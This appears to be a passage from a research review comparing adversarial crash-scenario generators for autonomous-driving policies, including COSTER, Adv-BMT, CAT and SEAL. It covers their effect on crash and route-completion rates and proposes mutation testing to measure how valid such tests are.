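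COSTER, from Kim and Choi's *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026), generates crashes backwards. It places a new car in contact with the ego vehicle, then reconstructs how that car could have got there. A model of recorded traffic provides a plausible position, speed and heading for the car. COSTER sets the collision at the moment when the predicted speeds of nearby traffic vary most. Adv-BMT also works backwards, but places the new car at random and uses a fixed collision time.

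Kim and Choi trained on 1,000 scenarios from each generator, then tested on 200 ordinary Waymo scenes and a set of hard ones selected by the scoring method Stoler and colleagues used.

| Training scenarios | Generator's collision rate | Crashes, ordinary scenes | Crashes, hard scenes | Routes completed, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | not applicable | 17% | 32% | 30% |
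| CAT | 53.2% | 18% | 33% | 29% |
| SEAL | 60.8% | 16% | 27% | 35% |
| Adv-BMT | 100% | 20% | 38% | 26% |
| COSTER, one path per scene | 100% | 15% | 24% | 38% |
| COSTER, five paths per scene | 100% | 15% | 22% | 41% |

The comparison between Adv-BMT and COSTER is the best evidence in this section against ranking generators by collision rate. Both have a rate of 100% because their methods start from the crash. Yet training on Adv-BMT's scenarios raised the crash rate in hard scenes by 6 percentage points, while training on COSTER's lowered it by 8 to 10. A likely reason is that COSTER's scenarios are more realistic. Its adversary crossed the road boundary in 10.2% of its paths, compared with 62.3% for Adv-BMT's. The version with one path per scene is the fairer comparison because the other gives the policy extra variants to learn from.

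Kim and Choi, a separate team, also found that SEAL helped in hard scenes and CAT did not, which supports the SEAL paper's results. Both studies used the same simulator, source of recordings and method of choosing hard scenes, so a test on another dataset would be stronger confirmation.

### Training gains and test validity

A lower crash rate on recorded scenes shows that the policy learned something useful from the training scenarios. The policies trained on SEAL and COSTER also completed more routes, so they did not improve merely by stopping. But the gain is an average over hundreds of scenarios. A policy may improve even if half of the crashes in its training set are unavoidable, and an engineer cannot tell from the gain which crashes are avoidable and worth studying.

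A useful generator can also score badly. If it finds one serious and very rare fault in a good driving system, it has done what a tester wants, but training on that scenario would hardly change the crash rate on 100 or 200 recorded scenes. These experiments also used small learned policies that crash in more than a fifth of hard scenes. Scenarios that teach such a policy basic caution may reveal nothing about software that already drives well.

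Stoler and colleagues' recorded test scenes also have a weakness, because the other cars follow their recorded paths and can't react. In one example, the policy trained on CAT hesitates while merging, slows down and is hit from behind, though a real driver behind it might have braked. Replaying the human driver's path succeeded in 97% of the hard scenes, so nearly all of them are solvable, but some of the crashes may still have happened more because the other cars couldn't react than because the policy drove badly.

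To measure test validity more directly, researchers could plant known faults in driving software and count how many each generator exposes. Software engineers do this with ordinary programs and call it mutation testing. One faulty version might ignore pedestrians on the kerb, and another might brake half a second late. A generator would get credit for a fault only if the faulty version crashes and the original software, facing the same attack, does not. Ramming would earn little credit, because it usually makes both versions crash. Researchers would have to plant faults that resemble real ones and keep them secret from the generator's designers, who could otherwise tune the generator to find them.
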